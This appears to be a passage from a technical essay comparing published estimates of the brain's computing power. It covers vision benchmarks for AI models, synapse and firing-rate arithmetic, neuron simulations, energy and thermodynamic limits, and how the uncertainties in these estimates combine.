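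Current models can also fail on still images. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions that ordinary people find easy, such as counting objects, following a line through a tangle or reading a misspelled word. They kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. They gave eight models three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no model scored higher on counting. In an earlier round of testing, it counted 56, 78 and 121 matching rings in a picture that contained 106.

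These scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably. The scores are also changing quickly. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 37.2% of the same questions. But the failures are real, because people could answer every question from the image alone. *BabyVision* (2026) reports similar weaknesses on visual tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do. In *AppCon-Bench*, people were significantly better than the models at matching materials by their appearance.

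There is good evidence that networks match people at naming objects, including many distorted ones, and at some judgments of shape. But no single network in these studies matches people across the full range of visual tasks. Estimating the brain's computing power by scaling up the computation an object recognizer uses assumes that the remaining tasks take about as much computation per neuron. If counting, tracking and understanding motion need more, the estimate is too low.

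### Whether larger networks are more like the visual system

Carlsmith points out that a network can match human performance without making the mistakes humans make. But if larger networks processed images more like the cortex does, that would be a reason to use a large one in the estimate, since it might perform a larger share of the cortex's functions.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this with more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in four areas of monkeys' visual systems, from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. They also compared the objects that each network confused with the ones that primates confuse. A score of 1 is the best that the data allow. The scores followed two curves:

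match to behavior = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computing used in training, in units of 10^13 FLOPs. As C grows, the match to behavior approaches 1, but ten times as much computing closes only 13% of the remaining gap, and closing half of it takes about 100,000 times as much. The match to neurons levels off at 0.48. These limits are extrapolations, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

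An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), found that networks became worse at modeling the inferotemporal cortex as their performance improved. The two studies disagree about whether the match declines or levels off, but neither found that it keeps improving as networks become more accurate.

How closely networks match human perception varies by task. In *AppCon-Bench*, larger models agreed with people about materials more than smaller ones did. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared networks with people judging depth at 16 points in each image and found that a more accurate network was not necessarily more like a person. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how 15 image encoders and 30 larger models group shapes in charts and photographs. Models that grouped shapes as people do in one task did not reliably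 do so in another.

The task a network learns can matter as well as its size. VGGT uses an existing image network, DINOv2-Large, as its first stage and adds layers trained on multiple views of a scene. DINOv2-Large alone scored 28.5 on the shape task, compared with 83.0 for VGGT. People were right 92.5% of the time on the trials where VGGT was most confident and 63.0% of the time on those where it was least confident.

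Gokce and Schrimpf found that extra computing improved the match to V1 less than the match to any other area they tested. This is the most relevant finding for estimates that scale up from V1. Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with CoAtNet-7 raises the estimate for the brain 2,600-fold, but there is little evidence that the larger network does more of what V1 does.

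## Counting synapses and simulating neurons

The mechanistic method starts from the brain's parts, so it doesn't need a program that already does what the retina or cortex does. In its simplest form, it counts the signals that pass between neurons. When a neuron fires, a pulse travels down its output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, and at each one it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The estimate is

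operations per second = synapses × signals per second at each synapse × operations per signal

For the whole brain, Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, and 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The same calculation works for V1, which has about 350 million neurons. If each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the average range for neurons in the brain, V1 has between 3.5 × 10^11 and 3.5 × 10^12 synapses. With Carlsmith's other numbers, the estimate for V1 is between 3.5 × 10^10 and 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The true synapse count is probably toward the high end, because the tiny cells of the cerebellum lower the brain's average. Even so, most of this range is below the 10^14 multiplications per second that Kurzweil assigned in 1990 to edge detection in a single eye.

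### Synapse counts and firing rates

In 1989 Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals per second and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and five bits of information per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

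Kurzweil based his 1990 figure on the arithmetic of filters. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he counted connections instead. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He gives the same total for the brain in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, and describes a hundred trillion connections computing at once. This estimate doesn't depend on how a program finds edges, so the filtering methods that undermine his 1990 figure by needing less computation don't affect it.

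In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept the hundred trillion connections and based the rate on a reset time of five milliseconds. He also gave an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality, which allows about 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the way signals interact in a neuron's branches. The book also gives two lower estimates from the functional method. The estimate of 10^14 scales up a program by Lloyd Watts that locates sounds, and the estimate of 10^15 scales up a University of Texas simulation that used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum.

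| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Published total | Total with one signal per second and one operation per signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^14 |

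The published totals differ by up to a factor of a thousand, but those in the last column differ by only a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how often neurons fire and how much computation each signal takes.

The high firing rates are almost certainly wrong as averages. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second in a burst, and a reset time of five milliseconds would allow 200, but the brain's energy supply limits the average rate. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated from that supply that neurons in the human cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Carlsmith settled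 on 0.1 to 1 times a second, and several neuroscientists he consulted used 1 to 10.

Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, estimated that a honeybee's brain, which has about a million neurons, performs 10 teraflops, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The most powerful computers of the time reached about 10^10. They called the estimate rough and conservative but didn't explain how they made it. It works out to 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron. If each neuron had 1,000 synapses that each received one signal per second, every signal would require 10,000 FLOPs. Scaling this up by neuron count to a human brain gives nearly 10^18 FLOP/s, about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

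### What a signal costs

Carlsmith's low figure of one FLOP per signal is based on treating a synapse as a single stored number, called its weight. When a pulse arrives, the simulation adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a pulse is either present or absent.

Carlsmith's high figure of 100 allows for processes that the single addition leaves out. Sarpeshkar, for example, allows 40 FLOPs for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable. At some, fewer than one pulse in ten releases any of the chemical that carries the signal across, while at others more than nine in ten do. Carlsmith guesses that a program could imitate this unreliability with random numbers, which would take little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls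 the randomness in a more complicated way.

The estimate also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no signal is arriving, and this assumption affects the result more than either complication. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a program that does one FLOP per signal.

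The program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update a neuron's voltage a thousand times for every pulse the neuron sends, so simulating the firing can take about as much computation as simulating the synapses. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. For learning, he allows up to 100 FLOPs per signal.

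The brain has other ways of signaling, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and cells called glia that respond to nearby synapses. Many of these signals are slow or spread over many cells at once, so a program wouldn't need to update them as often or as finely. Carlsmith expects them to add little to the computing power needed, partly for this reason and partly because neuroscientists who build models tend to treat them as secondary. He describes his look at them as cursory.

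### From simple neurons to molecules

A simulation can represent a neuron in more or less detail. An integrate-and-fire model adds up the neuron's incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the currents through different kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) takes its operation counts for these models from a comparison by Izhikevich. Simulating one neuron for one millisecond takes 5 FLOPs with integrate-and-fire and 1,200 with Hodgkin-Huxley. Simulating 10^11 neurons in real time would therefore take 5 × 10^14 or 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, excluding synapses.

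A neuron model that takes more computation doesn't necessarily fire more realistically. Izhikevich simplified the Hodgkin-Huxley equations into a model with two changing variables, while preserving the equations' overall behavior. His model takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond and reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing on a list he drew up, while Hodgkin-Huxley reproduced 19. The simpler model's variables don't correspond to particular channels, so a researcher studying how a drug affects a channel still needs the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

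These models treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons collect signals through long branches called dendrites, and the voltage varies along them. To model this variation, programmers divide the branches into compartments short enough that the voltage is nearly uniform within each, and treat each one as a small electrical circuit linked to its neighbors. With about 10,000 compartments per neuron, a model of the whole brain has 10^15 compartments. If each takes as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the total is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

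The simulation also has to advance in very small time steps. Sejnowski and Churchland explain that some of a neuron's processes are much faster than others, and the fastest one that matters limits the length of every step. In the early 1990s, a powerful workstation needed minutes to simulate one millisecond of activity in a single detailed model neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom extended this down to molecules. Their subject was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves as the original would. They estimated the computation and memory needed to run such a model in real time at different levels of detail:

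| What the model represents | Items to update | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Firing of single neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Voltages and currents in each branch | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| The same, with concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
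| The same, with states of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10,000 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

Two of the totals don't match their inputs. The second row uses 10 FLOPs per connection at each step, so its total should be 10^19. The third uses 1,000 FLOPs for each tenth of a millisecond, but Izhikevich's figure is for a whole millisecond, so its total should be about 10^21. These errors are small compared with the table's range of 28 orders of magnitude.

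The computation grows so fast because a more detailed model has more items and often updates them more frequently. A model of single molecules has ten billion times as many items as a model of firing neurons and updates them a trillion times as often.

How much detail a brain simulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a digital computer, small variations in the currents inside a chip don't change whether a circuit holds a 0 or a 1, so a program can imitate the computer without simulating the currents. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a simulation can't leave out the small ones. A brain simulation can stop at synapses if the chemistry inside them affects the rest of the brain only through a few quantities, such as the synapse's weight. Carlsmith applies a similar test, under which a process inside a cell matters for performing tasks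 only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.

Nobody knows where the brain's cutoff lies. At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation in Oxford, most respondents to an informal poll placed it between the firing of single neurons and the concentrations of small molecules. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, that range is 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that attendees of a brain emulation workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

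### A deep network for one neuron

The best evidence that imitating a single neuron takes a lot of computation comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes. They fed random signals into a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, and trained neural networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. That network predicted the timing of pulses very well and explained 94.6% of the variation in the simulated cell's voltage.

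The network takes input from 1,278 synapses over windows of 35 milliseconds. Its first layer does 1,278 × 35 × 128 multiplications per millisecond, or 5.7 million, and the other six layers do 3.4 million in total. Counting the additions too, that is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. A brain of 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

Nearly all of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which open only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already high. Nearby signals therefore strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

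The figure of 2 × 10^10 is an upper limit, since Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well. Some of the arithmetic is also avoidable. If each synapse receives about one signal per second, only one or two of the 1,278 inputs are active in any millisecond, so nearly all the first layer's multiplications are by zero. Skipping these would eliminate most of the first layer's arithmetic, which is more than half of the total. The network also needs no less computation than the kind of simulation it imitates. Simulating a neuron with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments directly takes about 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The experiment therefore shows only that one attempt to find a shortcut failed, and a shortcut may still exist.

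It also doesn't show that a neuron can do whatever a seven-layer network can. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't run the supercomputer's other programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

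Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to expect that dendrites add little computation. A dendrite branches like a tree, so its signals merge as they approach the cell body. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 additions plus about 10 FLOPs to apply a threshold, or about 1,010 FLOPs in total. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to about 1,120. Even with as many thresholds as inputs, the most a tree allows, the total would be about eleven times as large as the point neuron's.

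This argument works for a program that processes every input at every step, but it is much weaker for one that uses a FLOP only when a signal arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one signal per second, such a program does about one addition per millisecond. If it also has to check 100 branches every millisecond, checking them takes up nearly all the computation and could raise the total a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith considered dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

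### Simulations that have run

Programs have simulated large numbers of neurons since at least 2000. Sandberg and Bostrom collected the examples in this table, except for the last row, which is more recent.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a cerebellum, 2000 | 244,000 | — | Cray T3E, 128 processors | 75 minutes |
| Network the size of a human brain, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 processors at 3 GHz | 50 days |
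| Patch of cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene | 99 minutes |
| Simple firing neurons, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 seconds |
| Whole mouse cortex, 2025 | over 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | about 32 seconds |

Izhikevich's 2005 simulation would have needed about four million times as much computing power to run in real time, or roughly 3.5 × 10^17 processor cycles per second. This is one of the few figures for a network the size of the human brain that comes from running a program. The program generated its connections by rule, so it didn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

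The 2006 simulation used Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with six compartments each. Sandberg and Bostrom divided the machine's rated speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s among the neurons to get half a million FLOP/s each. But the simulation ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time, so running it in real time would take about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron. A network of 86 billion such neurons would need nearly 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The six compartments account for only about 7 million FLOP/s per neuron. Most of the computation went into updating synapses, and estimates based on a machine's rated speed also count the time its processors spend waiting for data.

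The 2007 simulation had more than four times as many synapses and ran almost 600 times faster on the same type of machine. It used Izhikevich's simple neuron model and low firing rates, and its programmers reduced the number of messages between processors. The choice of model and the quality of the programming can therefore matter more than the number of neurons.

Mouse V1 is small enough to simulate in detail. In 2020 researchers at the Allen Institute published two versions of a model of it, each with about 230,000 neurons. One treats every neuron as a point, and the other gives dendrites to the roughly 50,000 neurons in the middle. They built the model from measurements of cells and connections and tested it with the kinds of images that experimenters show to mice.

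The institute then worked with Japanese researchers to simulate the whole mouse cortex, including branched neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's high estimate for a human brain. The mouse cortex has about a thousandth as many neurons as the human cortex, but the simulation still ran about 32 times slower than real time. A detailed simulation can therefore take far more computing than Carlsmith's range allows. However, the researchers wanted to study the biology of the cortex, and a program that only had to see as well as a mouse could leave out much of that detail.

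More computing power doesn't by itself make a simulation behave like an animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any modern computer is fast enough to simulate them, yet as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Open Philanthropy that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A wiring map doesn't include the strengths of the synapses or the properties of each cell.

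### Memory and moving data

Simulating a synapse takes very little arithmetic, but the program first has to fetch the synapse's weight from memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives typical figures for the energy computer hardware uses. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. At 10^15 signals per second, the additions would use 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and fetching the numbers would use 1.3 million watts.

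The brain avoids most of this data movement because a synapse both stores its weight and applies it, whereas an ordinary computer has separate memory and processors. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated from historical prices that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. They concluded that brain simulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

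Processors also have to exchange messages, because a neuron may have synapses on thousands of other neurons anywhere in the simulation. The 2007 simulation combined all the pulses going from one processor to another into a single message. Other simulations have kept all the parts of one dendrite on the same processor, or sent only the time and origin of each pulse. Detailed models require more communication because neighboring compartments affect each other continuously.

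In 1998 Bostrom expected speed to be a greater obstacle than memory. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. He assumed that a synapse stores about one byte and receives 100 signals per second, so a simulation would need at least 100 operations per second for each byte. A computer that was fast enough would therefore have more than enough memory. This conclusion depends on the high firing rate. At one signal per second, a synapse needs about one byte for each operation per second, and at 0.1 signals per second it needs ten. Sandberg and Bostrom later allowed eight bytes per connection, half of them to record where the connection leads, which makes memory matter even more.

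### Replacing groups of neurons

Bostrom's 10^17 is for a program that simulates each neuron separately. Moravec's 10^14, scaled up from the retina, is for efficient programs that replace groups of neurons. Bostrom took the thousandfold difference to measure how much redundancy such programs could remove. He doubted that the retina was more redundant than the cortex, because he expected evolution to have optimized low-level tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than higher thinking.

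He then argued that the saving would probably be available in practice. To simulate a brain neuron by neuron, researchers would have to know how an idealized neuron behaves and how the brain connects its neurons. He thought that by the time they knew that much, they could replace a whole module of 1,000 neurons with a program that did the same job with less computation. The computation required might fall to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, as in Moravec's estimate.

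As with Moravec's estimate, the difficulty is that a programmer has to know what a module does before writing a replacement for it. Bostrom conceded part of this in 1998, writing that if researchers had to build a whole brain before they could learn to build the modules, the modules would reduce the computing power needed only after human-level AI existed. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom described an important hypothesis of emulation, that researchers can simulate a brain without knowing what its modules do if they have a complete list of its parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbors.

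Researchers understand a few small circuits well enough to consider replacing them with simpler programs. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles, and a program could produce a rhythm without simulating any neurons. In locusts, one neuron helps the animal escape from approaching objects by carrying out something close to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. But Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its mechanisms allow it to change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models of it can't do. In most of the brain, nobody knows what the circuits do, so nobody can tell whether a replacement leaves out something important.

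Machine learning can produce a replacement for a module that nobody understands, as the retina networks showed, but it needs recordings of the module's inputs and outputs. Researchers can't yet record all the signals entering and leaving 1,000 neurons deep in the cortex. A trained replacement may not need less computation either. The seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron takes 20 million times as much computation as the 1,000 instructions per second that Moravec's figure allows.

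### What the brain's energy supply allows

Merkle checked his synapse count by asking how many signals the brain could afford. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he assumed that 10 of them go to useful computation. Many long axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimeter apart, and a pulse travels by jumping from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that works like a small capacitor, which the cell then has to recharge. From the membrane's area, Merkle estimated a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads. The voltage acting on the sodium ions that rush in is about 0.11 volts, so the energy per jump is

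½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² = 5 × 10^-15 joules

At 10 watts, the brain can pay for 2 × 10^15 of these jumps per second.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synapse operations. A person can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds. A signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row in that time, and Merkle guessed that it travels about 100 millimeters. That makes one synapse per millimeter, so the brain can do about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second, a fifth of the 10^16 he got by counting synapses.

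The energy per jump is better founded than the conversion from jumps to signals at synapses. Merkle's millimeter is the distance between successive synapses along a chain of neurons. A single axon has many branches and can form many synapses within a millimeter, so one pulse may deliver far more signals than he allowed, but axons without the insulating sheath use more energy over the same distance. The result is a useful check on the firing rate but not a strict limit on signals at synapses.

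Physics sets a much higher limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, using a smaller energy per bit. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of 10^28 operations per second that treats microtubules as switches flipping every nanosecond. If each operation erased a bit, the brain would give off at least 30 million watts of heat.

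The limit applies only to erasing information. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post, points out that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The post disputes a claim by the AI writer Jacob Cannell that the brain is close to the limits of efficiency. Cannell estimated that an 8-bit multiplication with analog signals, like those in a synapse, takes about 6,000 electronvolts. At 20 watts, that allows 2 × 10^16 multiplications per second. The post calculates that a digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts in principle, which would allow at least 4 × 10^20 per second. Only the higher figure is a limit set by thermodynamics, since Cannell explained in his reply that he meant the limits for conventional computers, which lose energy whenever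 they send a signal along a wire.

Measurements of the brain's energy use suggest that it operates far from that limit. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, calculated that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, reports that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Dividing the whole brain's 20 watts by the ideal energy per bit therefore overstates its computation, both because most of the energy goes to other things and because the rest yields far fewer bits than physics permits.

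If computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts at 10^8 times the ideal energy per bit, it produces about 3 × 10^11 bits per second. Matching the cortex could still take more than 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, because a program may need many operations to produce each bit. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron receives 2,000 to 2,500 signals for each pulse it sends. A program that adds up those signals does at least 2,000 operations to decide whether to send one pulse, which carries only a few bits.

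An energy limit on the brain also doesn't limit how much computing power a simulation of it might need. When molecules in a cell collide, they follow physical laws without erasing any information, so Landauer's principle doesn't require their motion to use any energy. A digital computer that tracks the same molecules has to calculate every step, which is how Sandberg and Bostrom arrive at 10^43 FLOP/s for a brain that runs on 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more FLOP/s than Landauer's principle suggests, but he doesn't consider the argument airtight. The argument also assumes that a computer can do the brain's useful work with about as many operations as the brain erases bits.

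## Which assumptions produce the spread

Kurzweil's figure for edge detection in one eye, 9 × 10^13 multiplications per second, is 90,000 times Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second for the retina. Both figures are products of the same four quantities, so dividing each of Kurzweil's numbers by Moravec's shows how much each quantity contributes to the gap.

| | Moravec | Merkle | Kurzweil, 1990 | Kurzweil ÷ Moravec |
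|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points processed | 10^6 | 10^6 | 10^8 | 100 |
| Operations per point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Filter sizes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Repetitions per second | 10 | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| Operations per second | 10^9 | 10^10 | 9 × 10^13 | 90,000 |

Merkle's total differs from Moravec's only because Merkle assumes a higher repetition rate. His rate is also higher than Kurzweil's, which would have given him a total of 3 × 10^9.

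The two factors of 100 have mostly the same cause. Kurzweil's image has ten times as many points in each direction, or 100 times as many overall, so a filter that covers the same patch of the scene needs 100 times as many weights. If his image is reduced to a million points and his filter to 10 by 10, the first two rows match Moravec's exactly. (The match in the second row is partly luck, because Moravec based his 100 instructions on his experience with robot vision programs, not on a filter of that size.) Counting photoreceptors instead of optic nerve fibres therefore accounts for a factor of 10,000 in the 90,000-fold difference, as long as the program applies its filters directly.

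Multiplying Moravec's retina figure and Kurzweil's eye figure by Moravec's scaling factor of 100,000 gives 10^14 and 9 × 10^18 operations per second for the whole brain. Kurzweil's result is still 90,000 times Moravec's, because both figures are multiplied by the same number. The gap can grow if the scaling factor varies too. Moravec's figure implies 10^12 for the brain with the lowest factor in Carlsmith's range, 1,000, while Kurzweil's implies 9 × 10^19 with the highest, 1,000,000, which is 90 million times as much.

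Kurzweil's own figure for the brain, based on a count of connections he also gives in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, is 2 × 10^16. That is 450 times less than the figure of about 10^19 obtained by scaling up his estimate for the eye. A more efficient filter could close a gap of that size. For example, shrinking the image before filtering it would lower his 1990 figure more than 600-fold.

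### The main estimates side by side

The brain figure in the Kurzweil 1990 row uses Moravec's scaling factor. The last column gives operations per second, in the unit each author used.

| Estimate | What the program has to match | Operation counted | Scaling factor | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | rate at which neurons can change state | instructions | none | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | edge and motion detection in the retina | operations | 10^4 | 10^13 |
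| Merkle, 1989 | center-surround filtering in the retina | analog additions | 100 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | signals at synapses | synapse operations | none | 2 × 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | edge detection in one eye | multiplications | 10^5 | 10^19 |
| Moravec, 1998 | edge and motion detection in the retina | instructions | 10^5 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | signals at synapses | bits, treated as operations | none | 10^17 |
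| Kurzweil, 1999 | signals at connections | calculations | none | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | firing of single neurons | FLOPs | none | 10^19 (published as 10^18) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | voltages and currents in each branch | FLOPs | none | 10^21 (published as 10^22) |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | pulses of ganglion cells | FLOPs | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | object recognition | FLOPs | 10^3 to 3 × 10^7, with the allowance for reliability | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
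| Carlsmith, 2020 | signals between neurons | FLOPs | none | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Merkle concluded from his two rows and his energy calculation that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Four of the nine later estimates (Moravec's from 1998 and all three of Carlsmith's) reach into that range, and the other five lie above it. Kurzweil's 1990 figure is high because of his direct filter. Sandberg and Bostrom's two are high because their simulations update every connection or compartment at least 1,000 times a second. For their figures, Bostrom in 1998 and Kurzweil in 1999 assumed that each synapse receives 100 or 200 signals per second.

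### What the authors disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, and Carlsmith assumed 0.1 to 1. The brain's energy budget makes it almost certain that Bostrom's figure is too high. At one signal per second, his calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^15 instead of 2.5 × 10^17. The retina's size and number of synapses are also facts that researchers could measure better.

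Moravec's 10^9 for the retina and the 10^13 to 10^14 that Carlsmith got from neural networks could both be right, because they are estimates for different tasks. Moravec wanted a program that finds edges and motion, while the networks have to reproduce the pulses of each ganglion cell, so measurement can't settle the gap. People who repeat the estimates often leave out which task each one is for. *Artificial Stupidity*, for example, reports Moravec's 100 million MIPS for replicating human function and Bostrom's 10^17 as the most that the brain uses. It doesn't mention that Moravec's figure is for programs that replace whole groups of neurons, while Bostrom's is for simulating the neurons one at a time.

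Some of the spread also comes from counting different units. Merkle's synapse count gives at least 100 times as many operations for the same brain as his retina calculation does, partly because a synapse operation is a smaller unit than an analog addition.

The efficiency of the program is a separate assumption. Two people who agree on the anatomy, the target and the unit can still differ by a factor of 25 if one applies a wide filter directly and the other splits it into one-dimensional passes. Kurzweil's figure of 10,000 multiplications per point differs mainly for this kind of reason. His three filters and 10^8 points follow from his choice of target. He wanted filtered values for the whole image at several scales, while Moravec wanted only as many results as the optic nerve has fibres. The repetition rate depends on both physiology and the choice of target. Physiologists can measure how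 fast a light has to flicker before people stop noticing, but whoever makes the estimate still has to decide whether the program must detect flicker everywhere in the image.

### How the uncertainties combine

When an estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers, its likely error is larger than the error in any one of them but much smaller than the worst case. Suppose an author multiplies four numbers and gets 10^14. Each number is equally likely to be ten times too low, about right, or ten times too high, and the errors have nothing to do with one another. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely combinations:

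| True value | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The full range runs from 10^10 to 10^18, a factor of a hundred million, but the true value is between 10^12 and 10^16 in 71 of the 81 combinations, or 88%. The ends are unlikely because they require every error to be in the same direction. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the likely total error, measured in powers of ten, grows with the square root of the number of factors, while the worst case grows in proportion to the number. Going from four factors to sixteen doubles the likely error and quadruples the worst case.

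This matters for how to read a published range. Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 comes from multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones. For signals at synapses, the number of synapses is uncertain by half a power of ten either way, the firing rate by another half, and the FLOPs per signal by a whole one. If these errors are independent, the combined error is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.2 powers of ten either way.

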